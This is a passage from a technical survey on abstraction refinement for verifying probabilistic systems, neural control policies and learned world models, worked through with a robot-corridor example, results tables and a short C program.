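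A counterexample also has to specify choices. In a Markov decision process, each state has one or more probability distributions over next states, and one must be chosen before the next state is sampled from it. An abstraction of a random system is usually a Markov decision process even if the system itself involves no choices, because two states in one cell can have different distributions over the next cells, and a sound abstraction has to allow both. A strategy fixes the choice in every cell, and a verifier checks the system under the worst possible strategy.

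An abstract counterexample is a start cell and a strategy for which the probability of reaching an unsafe cell exceeds the limit. It is feasible if the probability also exceeds the limit from at least one concrete start state in that cell under the same strategy.

### Two feasible paths, one spurious counterexample

A robot starts at position x across the width of a hallway, where x is a whole number from 0 to 100. It enters the left corridor with probability 0.3, the right corridor with probability 0.3, and a charging station otherwise. Its position x stays the same as it drives. The left corridor has a hole at positions 0 to 39, and the right corridor has one at positions 61 to 100. The probability of falling into a hole must not exceed 0.5.

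The first abstraction has one cell for all the starting positions, one for each corridor, one for the holes and one for the safe places. The cells for the left and right corridors each contain some states from which the robot falls and some from which it doesn't, so under the worst strategy the robot falls in either corridor. The two unsafe paths have a probability of 0.3 each, and their total of 0.6 exceeds the limit.

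| Start position | Falls in the left corridor | Falls in the right corridor | Actual probability of falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 39 | Yes | No | 0.3 |
| 40 to 60 | No | No | 0 |
| 61 to 100 | No | Yes | 0.3 |

A robot that starts at 20 can follow the first path, and one that starts at 80 can follow the second, so testing the paths one at a time does not show that the counterexample is spurious. It is spurious because it adds the risks of two different start positions, and no single start position has a risk above 0.3.

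### Testing the paths together

In *Probabilistic CEGAR* (2008), Hermanns, Wachter and Zhang extended the refinement loop to such cases. They verified communication protocols written as programs with known probabilities, so none of their models were learned. If the probability computed on the abstraction exceeds the limit p, their method checks the counterexample as follows.

1. List the unsafe paths under the strategy, starting with the most probable. Test each path separately and keep the feasible ones.
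2. Once the paths in this collection have a total probability above p, find the largest probability m that any single start state can realise.
3. Let r be the total probability of the unsafe paths outside the collection. If m > p, the counterexample is real. If m + r ≤ p, it is spurious. Otherwise the answer is still open, and the method collects more paths.

To find m, the method computes the weakest precondition of each path i, which is the set Eᵢ of start states from which a run can follow that path. It then looks for a start state s that maximises the sum of the probabilities pᵢ of the paths whose sets Eᵢ contain s. This is a MAX-SMT problem, in which a solver satisfies the constraints with the greatest total weight when it can't satisfy them all. The program attaches probabilities to commands, so they don't vary between the states in a cell. Every concrete run along an abstract path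 therefore has the same probability, which is why the method can sum the pᵢ.

For the robot, E₁ contains the positions from 0 to 39 and E₂ contains those from 61 to 100. They don't overlap, so m = 0.3. Both unsafe paths are already in the collection, so r = 0 and the counterexample is spurious. If other unsafe paths with a total probability of 0.3 were outside the collection, m + r would be 0.6 and we couldn't yet tell whether the counterexample was spurious.

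The method also stops collecting paths and refines after a user-set number of infeasible ones. An infeasible path yields new predicates by interpolation, as in the ordinary loop. If every path is feasible but no start state realises enough of them, the method looks for a predicate that separates the start states of the best combination from the others. For the robot, "x is at most 50" would work, as would any cut from 39 to 60.

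This predicate also divides the corridor cells, which is necessary. If the loop split only the start cell, both halves would still lead into the same two undivided corridor cells, and the worst strategy would still reach 0.6 from either half. Hermanns and colleagues describe their choice of predicate as a heuristic that may fail to remove the counterexample.

Their tool, PASS, did best when most of a model's detail was irrelevant to the property. On a wireless network protocol with 12.6 million states, PASS took 306 seconds and the leading conventional checker, PRISM, took 2,024. With a longer maximum sending time, PASS took 311 seconds and PRISM did not finish within the two-hour limit. On a file transfer protocol with about 10,000 states, PASS took 91 seconds and PRISM took 26, because the refined abstraction ended up as large as the original model. PASS could also prove one property of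 that protocol for files of any length above 16, even though allowing any such length makes the model infinite.

*A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) addressed the same problem in the same year. Gaiser and Esparza's *Probabilistic Abstractions with Arbitrary Domains* describes later methods for probabilistic programs, which compute a lower bound on the risk as well as an upper bound and refine the abstraction to improve both.

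### Four ways to be spurious with a neural policy

Vinzent and colleagues (2026) combined this method with their earlier loop for known dynamics under a neural policy. The policy always picks the same action in the same state, but the action's outcome is random. The policy adds two sources of spuriousness to the two that Hermanns and colleagues handled.

| What fails | If one ignores the policy | If one includes the policy |
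|---|---|---|
| A single path | No run of the system can follow it | The system allows it, but the policy picks a different action |
| A set of paths | No single start state allows enough of them | One start state allows enough of them, but the policy does not follow them all from any common start |

The tool first looks for the problems in the middle column, because those queries don't involve the network. For a single path, it uses the same repairs as the 2023 loop, including witness splitting.

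The ideal check for the bottom right case would find the largest probability that the policy realises from any one start state. Few solvers support this because it is a MAX-SMT problem that includes a network. Instead, the tool takes the best set of paths it found without the policy and checks whether the policy follows all of them from a common start state. If it does, the policy is unsafe. Otherwise, the counterexample may still be real. Suppose three paths have probability 0.3 each and the limit is 0.5. The tool may test the first two and find no start state from which the policy follows both, although the policy would follow the first and third from some start state. The tool then refines the abstraction unnecessarily, but it does not declare the policy safe.

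### Splitting between start witnesses

When a set of paths fails, Vinzent and colleagues use start-witness splitting. The tool collects a few start states that can each follow at least one of the paths. For every state variable v, it adds the predicate "v ≤ c" for each value c that v takes in these states, except the largest.

Suppose the tool's two witnesses for the robot are positions 20 and 80, so the new predicate is "x is at most 20". Positions 21 to 39 still share a cell with positions 61 to 100, so the same counterexample comes back with a start above 20. The next witnesses for the left corridor might be 30 and then 35. Refinement ends when a cut is made at 39, after at most 40 rounds. The method of Hermanns and colleagues would need only one cut here, because it separates the full sets of start states. Computing those sets is harder when a path's feasibility also depends on a neural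 policy.

With finitely many states, the loop must end if each round separates two states that shared a cell. Start-witness splitting always separates two such states because at least two of the witnesses are different states. If one start state could follow every path in the set, the check would have succeeded.

With real-valued positions, the loop may never finish. Suppose the hole in the left corridor covers all positions below 40. The witnesses could then be 20, 30, 35, 37.5 and so on, each halfway between the last cut and 40.

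### Results for neural policies

The benchmarks are the planning problems from the earlier studies, modified so that random outcomes can make a run unsafe. In Blocksworld, for example, a block may fall onto the table. The policies again have two hidden layers of 16 to 64 neurons.

The tool can test a given limit or search for the worst-case risk. The search maintains an interval whose upper end is the abstraction's worst-case probability and whose lower end is the probability of the paths that the tool has confirmed. A run finishes when the interval is at most 0.05 wide. Of the 32 runs, 16 finished within 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory. Ten of those gave intervals from at least 0.95 to 1, which means that the policy almost always fails from its worst start state. The other six were all in Blocksworld.

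| Policy | Neurons per layer | Worst-case risk | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks, ignoring costs | 16 | 0.37 to 0.41 | 18 s |
| 4 blocks, ignoring costs | 32 | 0.25 to 0.27 | 33 s |
| 4 blocks, ignoring costs | 64 | 0.17 to 0.19 | 7,553 s |
| 6 blocks, ignoring costs | 32 | 0.27 to 0.30 | 14,227 s |
| 4 blocks, using costs | 16 | 0.34 to 0.36 | 44 s |
| 4 blocks, using costs | 32 | 0.27 to 0.28 | 1,145 s |

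Ten of the 16 unfinished runs, including all four in Transport, only established that the risk is between 0.1 and 1. Another five narrowed it to an interval less than 0.3 wide.

The number of paths was often the obstacle. In eight runs, the tool collected more than 10,000 paths for a single counterexample, and six of those runs did not finish. The tool was still adding paths to bring their total probability above the limit, so its cutoff for very improbable paths would not have helped. This problem was especially common for policies with an applicability filter, which restricts them to possible actions, and nine of the 13 runs with such policies timed out. In Transport, by contrast, the path sets were small, and checking single paths against the policy took almost all the time spent on counterexamples. Random outcomes added little to the time needed to compute the abstraction.

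Searching for the risk was often about as fast as testing a given limit. For one filtered policy with 32 neurons per layer, the search took 2,056 seconds to establish that the risk was at most 0.5, while a direct test of that limit did not finish. For an unfiltered policy of the same size, the direct test was faster, taking 399 seconds compared with 1,145 for the search.

Vinzent and colleagues also tried five general probabilistic model checkers (Storm, PRISM, ePMC, Modest and PET) on the problems, translating the network into each tool's input language. Only Storm's explicit engine, which enumerates states one by one, solved anything. It took 180 seconds on a six-block problem that the refinement loop solved in 79. Some of the checkers can't handle real-valued variables, so their version of the network used rounded values. The comparison shows that a straightforward translation works badly,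 but a checker built to handle networks might do much better.

### How a noisy network becomes a table of intervals

In these policy problems, the probabilities are part of a known model. Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2022), in *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models*, study the case in which a network is the whole dynamics. The next state is

xₖ₊₁ = fₐ(xₖ) + vₖ,

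where fₐ is the trained network for action a and vₖ is random noise from a normal distribution with mean zero. The aim is to choose actions that make a task as likely as possible to succeed.

The network from the first section illustrates the construction. Let

f(x) = 0.5 ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 2) + 0.9,

with no actions to choose and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Noise can push the state below 0, so the cell A now contains everything up to 1. The other cells are again B = (1, 3] and the unsafe cell C, above 3.

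The probability of landing in C from a state x is 1 − Φ((3 − f(x))/0.5), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Across cell B, f(x) ranges from 1.4 to 3.4, so this probability ranges from 0.0007 to 0.79. The abstraction stores the lowest and highest probabilities for every pair of cells.

| From | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.21 to 0.58 | 0.42 to 0.79 | 0.00001 to 0.0007 |
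| B | 0 to 0.21 | 0.21 to 0.95 | 0.0007 to 0.79 |

The result is an interval Markov decision process if there are actions to choose from, and an interval Markov chain otherwise (*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, 2026). Robust value iteration computes bounds on the risk by working backwards from the last step. At each step, it computes the upper bound by assigning as much probability to the worst successors as the intervals allow, and the lower bound by favouring the best successors instead. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) uses Storm's version of this algorithm.

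In the example, the probability of exceeding 3 within two steps from A lies between 0.0003 and 0.62. The actual worst case, starting at x = 1, is about 0.015.

The noise here is normally distributed and has no maximum, so every safe state has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of jumping above 3 at the next step. Over unlimited time the state will almost certainly exceed 3, so asking whether it ever does is pointless. Adams and colleagues therefore consider tasks that can be completed, such as reaching a goal without first touching an obstacle or leaving a safe region.

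With several dimensions, computing the range of f exactly over a cell is intractable, so the method encloses it between linear functions, as other verifiers do. It also rotates and rescales the coordinates so that the noise acts independently along each axis. The probability of landing in a box-shaped cell is then a product of one-dimensional terms. If the enclosure is also a box, this probability is largest at the enclosure's closest point to the target cell's centre and smallest at its farthest corner. For each pair of cells, the method can therefore evaluate a formula twice instead of solving two optimisation problems. The resulting intervals may be wider than necessary, but they are sound, so the true probability of success from any state lies between the bounds computed for its cell.

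### Choosing a cell by its uncertainty

To decide where to refine, Adams and colleagues give each cell q the score

θ(q) = (p̂(q) − p̌(q)) · Σ (P̂(q′, a, q) − P̌(q′, a, q)),

where the sum runs over all actions a and all cells q′. The first factor is the gap between the upper and lower probability of success from q. The second adds up the widths of the intervals on transitions into q. (The printed formula has the first difference the wrong way round, which would make every score zero or negative.) A cell scores highly if its own outcome is uncertain and other cells are uncertain how likely they are to lead there. Each round splits a fixed number of the highest-scoring cells, in the direction in which the network's bounds stretch the cell most.

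In the example, the first factor can be the gap between the bounds on the two-step risk, which is 0.62 for A and 0.95 for B. The incoming widths add up to 0.58 for A and 1.11 for B. Multiplying the two factors gives scores of 0.36 and 1.06, so the method splits B. If it splits B at 2.067, the cut from the first section, the upper bound on the risk from A falls from 0.62 to 0.088.

The score measures uncertainty without using a counterexample, so the method never extracts a set of failing paths or tests whether a single start state could realise them. The score still depends on the task, because its first factor is zero wherever the outcome is already certain. But the method may split cells that no run from the intended start states visits, which counterexample-guided refinement would ignore. It does avoid the large path sets that stopped many of the policy runs.

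The path test of Hermanns and colleagues would also need changes to work on such a model. It relies on all runs along an abstract path having the same probability, but with a noisy network the probability of moving from B to C varies a thousandfold across the states in B. The revised test would have to maximise a probability that changes continuously with the start state, and integrate over the noise at every step. Simulating many runs from one start state is an alternative, but it could give only a statistical estimate of the risk from that state.

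### Case studies and later methods

Adams and colleagues tested their method on three models, using a laptop processor.

| Model | Networks | Task | Final number of cells | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 4 networks, 3 layers of 20 neurons | Visit two regions and avoid obstacles | 1,500 | 65 s |
| Car, three dimensions | 7 networks, 4 layers of 50 neurons | Overtake a stationary obstacle | A fifth of the equivalent uniform grid | 36 min |
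| Five dimensions | 3 networks, 5 layers of 100 neurons | Reach a goal and avoid obstacles | 15,000 | 2 h |

In the car model, the small cells ended up mainly in critical places such as the corners around the obstacle. In the five-dimensional model, the method could guarantee for much of the state space that the task would almost always succeed or almost always fail. This is a good result, because a uniform grid with 15,000 cells in five dimensions would have only about seven intervals per axis. The study doesn't report how long a uniform grid or a different splitting rule would have taken, so it is hard to tell how much the score contributed.

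Adams and colleagues argue that the error shrinks as the grid becomes finer. *Effective Stochastic Automata Model Checking by Interval Abstraction (extended version)* (2026) shows that smaller intervals do not always help, though it studies systems with random timers and no learned components. Suppose one timer goes off at a random time between 3 and 4, and another between 0 and 4, so the first goes off before the second with probability 1/8. Suppose also that the abstraction records only which of several equal intervals the second timer falls in, and allows either order whenever that interval overlaps the range from 3 to 4. With three intervals, the upper bound on this probability is 1/3. With five, it rises to 2/5, because two of the five overlap that range. The paper suggests that keeping all the old boundaries when adding new ones may prevent this, but does not prove that the error goes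 to zero. Adams and colleagues keep the old boundaries, since they split cells in two.

Other work applies interval abstractions to different learned components. *Promises of Deep Kernel Learning for Control Synthesis* (2023) uses a model that combines a neural network with a Gaussian process and provides uncertainty estimates. It refines the cells to make the intervals less conservative. Bacci and Parker, in *Verified Probabilistic Policies* (2022), apply them to policies that choose actions at random.

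*Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025) refines a model without adding states for the model checker to process. It divides each cell into smaller pieces called voxels, computes intervals for each voxel, and gives the whole cell the smallest lower bound and the largest upper bound. Different voxels can use different control inputs, which makes the abstraction more accurate. Computing the intervals takes longer with more voxels.

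The method used to compute the intervals also affects which transitions exist. According to *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026), one can choose the number of sampled runs so that each interval either excludes zero or is exactly zero, with a probabilistic guarantee. Bounds based on how far the dynamics can stretch distances enlarge the set of reachable states, so they may produce intervals that start at zero. A transition with such an interval may be impossible, much like a false transition in an ordinary abstraction.

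### Narrowing intervals with more data

When an algorithm estimates a finite model from recorded runs, a probability interval can be wide because the data contain few visits to a state, in which case the remedy is more data. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* tests this on a hidden Markov model with interval probabilities, in which a monitor estimates the risk of a violation from noisy observations alone. The method looks for sequences of observations on which the lowest and highest possible risk are far apart, then simulates more runs from the states that those sequences suggest. The set of states stays fixed.

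"Splitting" in this study therefore means dividing an observed sequence's uncertainty into two parts, the estimate of how the system reached its current state and the estimate of what will happen next. The method collects data for whichever estimate seems worse, while the version without splitting samples evenly along the whole sequence. The marginal benefit mentioned in the first section is thus not evidence about dividing cells.

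Targeted sampling mattered more than the choice between these two versions, though not on every model. On a coarse model of two robots, the monitor trained with targeted sampling came much closer to the best possible monitor than one trained without it. On one model of an aircraft landing, targeting made little difference. On the largest landing models, every method's estimates remained far from the best possible ones, perhaps because violations are so rare in those models.

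## What if a counterexample is real in the model but not in the world?

A learned network can be wrong, so it may produce an unsafe run that is impossible in the real environment, meaning the physical or simulated system that supplied the training data. The replays described so far check an abstract counterexample against the network, so a second replay, in the real environment, is needed to check whether the network is right.

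### Three outcomes of a replay

| Can the neural model follow the path? | Does the failure occur in the real environment? | What is wrong | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Not tested | The abstraction is too coarse | Split a cell |
| Yes | No | The learned model | Add the observed run to the data and retrain |
| Yes | Yes | The system itself | Stop and report the fault |

It makes sense to check the network first, because running it takes far less time than a real experiment.

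Suppose the network from the first section, with the constant 0.9, is the real environment, and training produced a model with the constant 1.1. States above 3 are again unsafe. From x = 1, the model predicts the run 1.6, 1.9, 2.05, 2.18, 2.36, 2.64, 3.07, so the counterexample is feasible in the model. The real run goes 1.4, 1.6, 1.7, 1.75 and so on, and never passes 1.8. The model is already off by 0.2 after the first step. If retraining corrects the constant, one split is enough to prove the model safe, as before. But all the new data come from states between 1 and 1.8, so they contain no information about the second unit, which only switches on above 2.

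A real run can also differ from the predicted one and still end in an unsafe state. In that case, the system has a fault and the model also needs correcting.

When the dynamics are known and the policy is a neural network, the second outcome means the equations are wrong, and retraining the policy on the same equations would not correct them. When the model is learned from logged traces, the first two outcomes are hard to tell apart because there is no separate network on which to replay the path.

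### What retraining does to the loop

Splitting a cell leaves the network unchanged, so most of the transitions computed earlier remain valid. Retraining changes the transition function everywhere, so the loop has to recompute the successors of every cell. It can still start from the old cells, since any partition of the states is a valid starting point, but paths that earlier splits removed may reappear.

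In the first section, we used a cut at 2.067 to prove that the network with the constant 0.9 is safe. Suppose retraining on new data raises the constant to 1. The top of the cell B₁ = (1, 2.067] now maps to 2.1, which lies in the next cell, and the abstraction has a path from that cell to the unsafe states. The proof no longer holds, even though the real environment has not changed.

A proof with some margin can still hold after the network changes slightly. The proof from the first section has a margin of 0.06, so it still holds for any retrained network that differs from the old one by at most 0.06 on the reachable cells.

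Retraining also removes the usual argument that refinement must eventually end. A finite system allows only finitely many splits, but the number of retrainings has no such limit. Gradient descent can fit the new run while making the network less accurate elsewhere, so an old false counterexample can return. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists this risk for methods that feed measured prediction errors back into a model, which may then forget rare dynamics and absorb the biases of the current policy.

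Strong assumptions can restore a limit. Suppose that the environment is deterministic, that every retrained network matches all recorded transitions to within ε, and that neither the environment nor any of the networks stretches distances by more than a factor of L. At a distance d from a recorded state, the network's error is then at most 2Ld + ε. If a replay reveals an error above 2ε, the state where it occurs must be more than ε/(2L) from every state recorded earlier. A bounded region can contain only finitely many such states. In the example, with L = 1.5 and ε = 0.05, at most 180 fit between 0 and 3. This maximum grows exponentially with the dimension, so the limit has little practical value for larger systems.

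A replay can also fail when no single step has a large error, because small errors accumulate over a long run. Retraining then has little error to correct, so it is better to verify the network with a small disturbance added at every step to cover the remaining error.

### Why one replay in a noisy environment refutes little

If the environment is random, a safe real run may just be luck. Suppose the model predicts a failure with probability 0.2. Even if the prediction is exactly right, four out of five runs will be safe on average. The chance of n safe runs in a row is 0.8ⁿ, which first falls below 5 per cent at 14 runs. For a smaller failure probability p, reaching that threshold takes roughly 3/p runs. The exact number is 99 for a predicted risk of 3 per cent and 2,995 for one in a thousand.

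Fourteen safe runs are evidence that the model overestimates the risk, but they do not show that the system is safe. If the true failure probability were 0.1, 14 safe runs would still occur 23 per cent of the time. If the permitted limit is 0.05, these runs are not enough to establish whether the system meets it.

A single failure is equally inconclusive when the requirement limits the probability of failure. A system that fails in exactly 5 per cent of runs has a 51 per cent chance of failing at least once in 14 runs. These calculations assume independent runs from the same starting state, which are hard to arrange with a physical machine.

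### Learning and refining a model from system logs

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2016) built this kind of statistical test into a refinement loop in *Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement*. Their method, LAR, starts from logged traces, without equations or a neural network. The property requires the probability of ever reaching a bad state to be at most r.

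LAR first replaces each logged state with the answers to a set of predicates. At the start, these are just the conditions in the property. It then learns a Markov chain from the shortened traces, usually with an existing algorithm called AALERGIA:

1. Arrange the traces in a tree, so that traces with the same beginning share a branch, and count how many traces pass through each node.
2. Merge two nodes if they end in the same abstract state and the observed frequencies of what follows are similar enough.
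3. Turn the counts into transition probabilities.

The algorithm merges similar nodes, and it sets the required similarity by weighing how well the chain fits the traces against the chain's number of states. For example, suppose 100 traces pass through one node and 90 of them continue to a second, similar node. The merged node has 190 visits. If the bad state follows 12 of them, the transition to it gets a probability of 12/190, or about 0.06.

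A probabilistic model checker then compares the chain's risk with r. If the risk is too high, the checker returns a set of paths whose total probability exceeds r. LAR cannot calculate the true probability of these paths, so it runs the system again and counts how many new traces follow one of them. After n runs, of which d match, it computes the ratio

(p₁/p₀)^d · ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))^(n−d), with p₁ = r + 0.05 and p₀ = r − 0.05.

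With the error rates that Wang and colleagues chose, LAR confirms the counterexample if the ratio is at least 19, rejects it as spurious if the ratio is at most 1/19, and otherwise keeps sampling. For r = 0.2, six matching runs in a row would be enough to confirm it, and 24 non-matching runs in a row would be enough to reject it.

Each test has at most a 5 per cent chance of error if the true probability is at least 0.05 away from r. Each round runs a new test, so the chance of at least one error over many rounds can be much higher.

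If the counterexample is spurious, LAR selects the transition whose probability in the chain most exceeds its frequency in the traces. It trains a linear support-vector machine to separate the logged states that made this transition from those that did not, and the boundary between them becomes a new predicate. LAR then learns a new chain from all the traces, including those from the test. Each round adds both data and a predicate, without establishing which was missing.

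#### The water-treatment results

The largest test case was a water-treatment plant whose traces record 25 sensors and 26 software variables. For safety reasons, Wang and colleagues used a simulator, which combines a translation of the plant's control software with differential equations for the water. The property limits the probability that the raw water tank runs too low. LAR started with traces containing 20,000 states in total. The table shows three simulator settings, with actual risks estimated from much longer simulations.

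| Setting | Actual risk | Limit r | Rounds | States in the learned chain | Risk in the learned chain | Risk with five times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.171 | 0.206 | 7 | 274 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.139 | 0.167 | 12 | 930 | 0.141 | 0.189 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.400 | 20 | 974 | 0.227 | 0.300 |

LAR correctly classified all three settings as safe. The baselines, AALERGIA and a genetic algorithm, did not use refinement. Neither produced a chain from the full traces within two hours, and both gave a risk of 1 when they used only the property's own predicate. Refinement therefore helped find a useful level of detail.

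The verdicts are less reliable than they appear. For the last column, the researchers kept LAR's final predicates and learned a new chain from five times as many traces. In setting 2, the risk rose above the limit, so LAR's positive verdict depended on the smaller sample. In setting 3, LAR's chain underestimated the actual risk by about a third. Such a chain would satisfy a limit of 0.25, which the simulated plant violates.

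LAR tests counterexamples on new runs but does not test "safe" verdicts this way. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and present the verdict as conditional on the learned chain being correct. The verdict is guaranteed only as the amount of data approaches infinity. The main experiments also contained no real faults to find, because Wang and colleagues set every risk limit 20 per cent above the actual risk.

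### Retraining the policy instead of the dynamics

*Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) alternates refinement with retraining, but it retrains only the policy. It treats the equations of motion as known and fixed, so the loop cannot detect errors in them.

As in *Learning on Abstract Domains*, the policy chooses one action per cell. To find a cell's successors, the tool runs the network once and then uses a numerical optimizer to find each coordinate's highest and lowest values after that action. A larger network therefore doesn't make verification slower.

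The abstraction is sound only if the optimizer finds the true extremes, and in the paper's own example it may not have. For a car with a position between 0 and 0.2, a speed between 0 and 0.02 and the action 0.001, the paper gives an upper bound of 0.0165 on the next speed. But under the stated equations, a car at position 0.2 and speed 0.02 reaches a speed of 0.0189. This may only be a mistake in the example, but a similar error in the tool could hide a transition.

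When a property fails, the tool halves the cells where it fails, along the dimensions used in the property, and continues training on the finer cells. Jin and colleagues do not check whether the counterexample is real, because the initial state that would lead to it is hard to identify. A false counterexample causes an extra round of training and verification, while a real one may disappear because the new policy behaves differently. Each new policy can also introduce new violations, so the process is not guaranteed to end.

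The refinement loop did end on all six control tasks in the study, including Mountain Car and balancing a pole on a cart. Jin and colleagues tested 16 combinations of network and property and compared the results with those of conventionally trained policies of similar size, which they checked with the verifier Verisig 2.0.

| | Trainify | Conventional training with Verisig 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Properties proved | 16 | 8 |
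| Undecided | 0 | 2 |
| Not supported by the verifier | 0 | 6 |
| Combinations with violations in simulation | 0 | 3 |

The proof counts make the difference look larger than it is, because six of the eight missing proofs concern properties that Verisig cannot express. The violations are stronger evidence that the new policies are safer. There were 12 in the pole-balancing task and 27 and 23 in two versions of another task. The average rewards were about equal.

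Verification was sometimes much faster and sometimes slower. For the larger Mountain Car network, it took 29 seconds compared with 3,709, and for a small benchmark system, it took 89 seconds compared with 4.6. These times are averages per round. The study does not report the number of rounds, so the total time is unknown. All the simulations used the same equations as the proofs, so no run tested the policies in a real environment.

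### Searching for faults on a surrogate

If each run of the real system takes hours, one can search for faults on a learned substitute and use the real system only to confirm them. Menghi, Nejati and colleagues (2019), in *Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models*, did this for a satellite model in which simulating one day takes about an hour and a half. Their tool, ARIsTEO, uses the refinement loop as a pattern for testing, without cells or proofs:

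1. Run the original model once and train a surrogate on the recorded inputs and outputs.
2. Search for an input that makes the surrogate violate the requirement. The search is guided by a number that measures how close each run comes to a violation.
3. Run the original model on that input. If it also violates the requirement, report the fault.
4. Otherwise, add the new run to the data, retrain the surrogate and search again, up to a fixed number of rounds.

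The surrogate can underestimate or overestimate the danger, so a search that finds no counterexample does not show that the system is safe. Menghi and colleagues compared 35 kinds of surrogate, including neural networks, and chose a simple linear one because searches using it found faults in the fewest rounds.

They then compared ARIsTEO with S-Taliro, an established tool that searches directly on the original model. They ran both tools on five smaller models that run quickly, and set the numbers of rounds so that the two tools would take equal time on the satellite model. ARIsTEO had between 5 and 15 rounds, and S-Taliro between 7 and 19. The table shows how often each tool found a violation, averaged over six such budgets with 100 repetitions each.

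| Model | ARIsTEO | S-Taliro |
|---|---|---|
| Smart home, one input | 6% | 6% |
| Smart home, two inputs | 7% | 8% |
| Automotive (AT) | 95% | 8% |
| Automotive (AFC) | 100% | 85% |
| Health care | 31% | 12% |
| Average | 48% | 24% |

ARIsTEO found violations twice as often. The difference is 24 percentage points, which the paper incorrectly describes as 24 per cent more violations. Most of that gain comes from one automotive model, and the surrogate made almost no difference on the two smart-home models.

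In the satellite case, the "real" system was itself a simulation. ARIsTEO found a violation for each of three requirements under two ranges of inputs, with each search taking about four hours. S-Taliro found none for the two strictest requirements in the same time, but it could complete only one run because each took about 2.3 hours. ARIsTEO found all of its violations in the first round, before any retraining. The case therefore supports searching on a surrogate but provides no evidence about refining one.

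### Failures that the model does not predict

Replaying counterexamples only exposes failures that the model predicts. If the model misses a failure that can occur in the real system, the verifier can prove the network safe and return no counterexample to replay.

Black-box checking also tests the "safe" verdict. Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis proposed it in *Black Box Checking* for systems whose internal structure is unknown. L* or a similar algorithm builds a finite machine from the system's responses, and a model checker searches that machine for a violation of the property. If it finds one, the tester replays it on the system and returns it to the learning algorithm if it is false. If the machine satisfies the property, the tester looks for an input on which the machine and the system differ, and learning continues if one is found. *AMC* (2002) describes an early tool that can also start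 from an existing, inaccurate model and improve it with each false counterexample.

This kind of retraining makes progress if the system is deterministic and has finitely many states. Each counterexample forces L* to add at least one state, so L* proposes at most n − 1 wrong machines for a system with n states. A neural network trained by gradient descent has no comparable guarantee.

The final comparison remains the weak point, as it was for recurrent networks, because the system's number of states usually has no known limit. Waga (2020), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking*, notes that a "satisfied" verdict is not always correct. His tool makes the comparison more likely to find faults by searching for inputs that bring the real system close to a violation. The genetic-algorithm version found violations of more properties, on average, than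 random testing or Breach, a leading falsification tool. The tool also reuses the learned machine when it checks several properties, so it needs fewer simulations.

Vaandrager and van den Bos (2026) point out that most applications run the model checker only on the final machine, although the original proposal was to check every intermediate one. They use 77 benchmark models to examine whether checking them all finds bugs sooner.

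World models for robots, which are networks that predict what a robot's camera will see after each action, are known to be too optimistic. They are trained mostly on successful demonstrations. *Beyond the Happy Path* (2026) found that when a robot fails to make proper contact with an object, pretrained models do barely better than assuming that nothing will move. A safety proof on such a model would be of little use for these failures, which are the cases it most needs to cover.

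Several studies from 2026 therefore add failures to the training data. These failures come from perturbed actions or imperfect policies rather than a model checker, so the studies cover only the retraining part of the loop. *Beyond the Happy Path* uses 62,000 simulated trajectories. Training on the simulated failures improved video prediction on 300 real failures by 0.68 decibels, or roughly 15 per cent less squared error per pixel. *WorldGuide* (2026) combines deliberate disturbances in a simulator with failures from half-trained policies, which lie closer to the boundary between success and failure. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) executes alternative actions to verify their outcomes, then retrains existing models on them.

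Correcting a model requires executing the actions in the real world. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* describes another method, Dream2Fix, which generates failures inside a world model and pairs them with corrections. These data may help train a policy, but they cannot show that the world model is wrong.

Correcting a world model's false predictions of success can have little effect on the finished policy. *Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action* (2026) reports that, when given noisy actions, a world model predicted successes that did not happen, and that training on noisy data reduced the gap between predicted and actual results. The researchers added 8,000 failed trajectories from a simulated pushing task and then trained a policy inside the model. Its average success rate rose from 17.3 to 18.5 per cent, while a policy that imitated the same data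 fell from 15.1 to 13.6 per cent. The 1.2-point gain is smaller than the reported variation of about 2 points, so it is weak evidence that the added failures improved the policy.

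## How does this compare with refinement for software and hybrid systems?

A property proved for a learned model may not hold in the real environment, because the model can be wrong. Software verification mostly avoids this problem because the tool analyses the same program that runs. Refinement has had its greatest practical success on software, and results there help to separate the difficulties of the refinement loop from those that neural networks add.

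### Refinement on a three-line program

Jhala and McMillan (2006), in *A Practical and Complete Approach to Predicate Refinement*, use this fragment of C:

```
x = i; y = j;
while (x != 0) { x--; y--; }
if (i == j) assert (y == 0);
```

The program copies i and j into x and y, then repeatedly subtracts 1 from both copies until x is 0. If i and j are equal, y should then be 0 too. The program is unsafe if the assertion on the last line can fail. If the variables can be any whole numbers, the program has infinitely many states.

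A cell now consists of a position in the program and a truth value for each predicate. Suppose the tool starts with the three conditions that appear in the program, x = 0, i = j and y = 0. The checker then finds a path that goes round the loop once and fails the assertion, because these predicates do not record whether x and y are equal when neither is 0.

To check the path, the tool writes it as a formula, with a new copy of a variable each time its value changes:

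x₁ = i, y₁ = j,

x₁ ≠ 0, x₂ = x₁ − 1, y₂ = y₁ − 1,

x₂ = 0, i = j, y₂ ≠ 0.

The three lines describe the start, one iteration of the loop, and the failed assertion. Since i = j implies x₂ = y₂ and therefore y₂ = 0, an SMT solver finds that no values satisfy all three, so the path is spurious.

The contradiction can also supply the missing predicate. If we divide the formula after its second line, a Craig interpolant is a formula that follows from the first part, contradicts the second, and mentions only variables that occur in both. Here those variables are i, j, x₂ and y₂, so the interpolant describes the program's state at that point. One interpolant is "if i = j, then x₂ = y₂", which gives the new predicate x = y.

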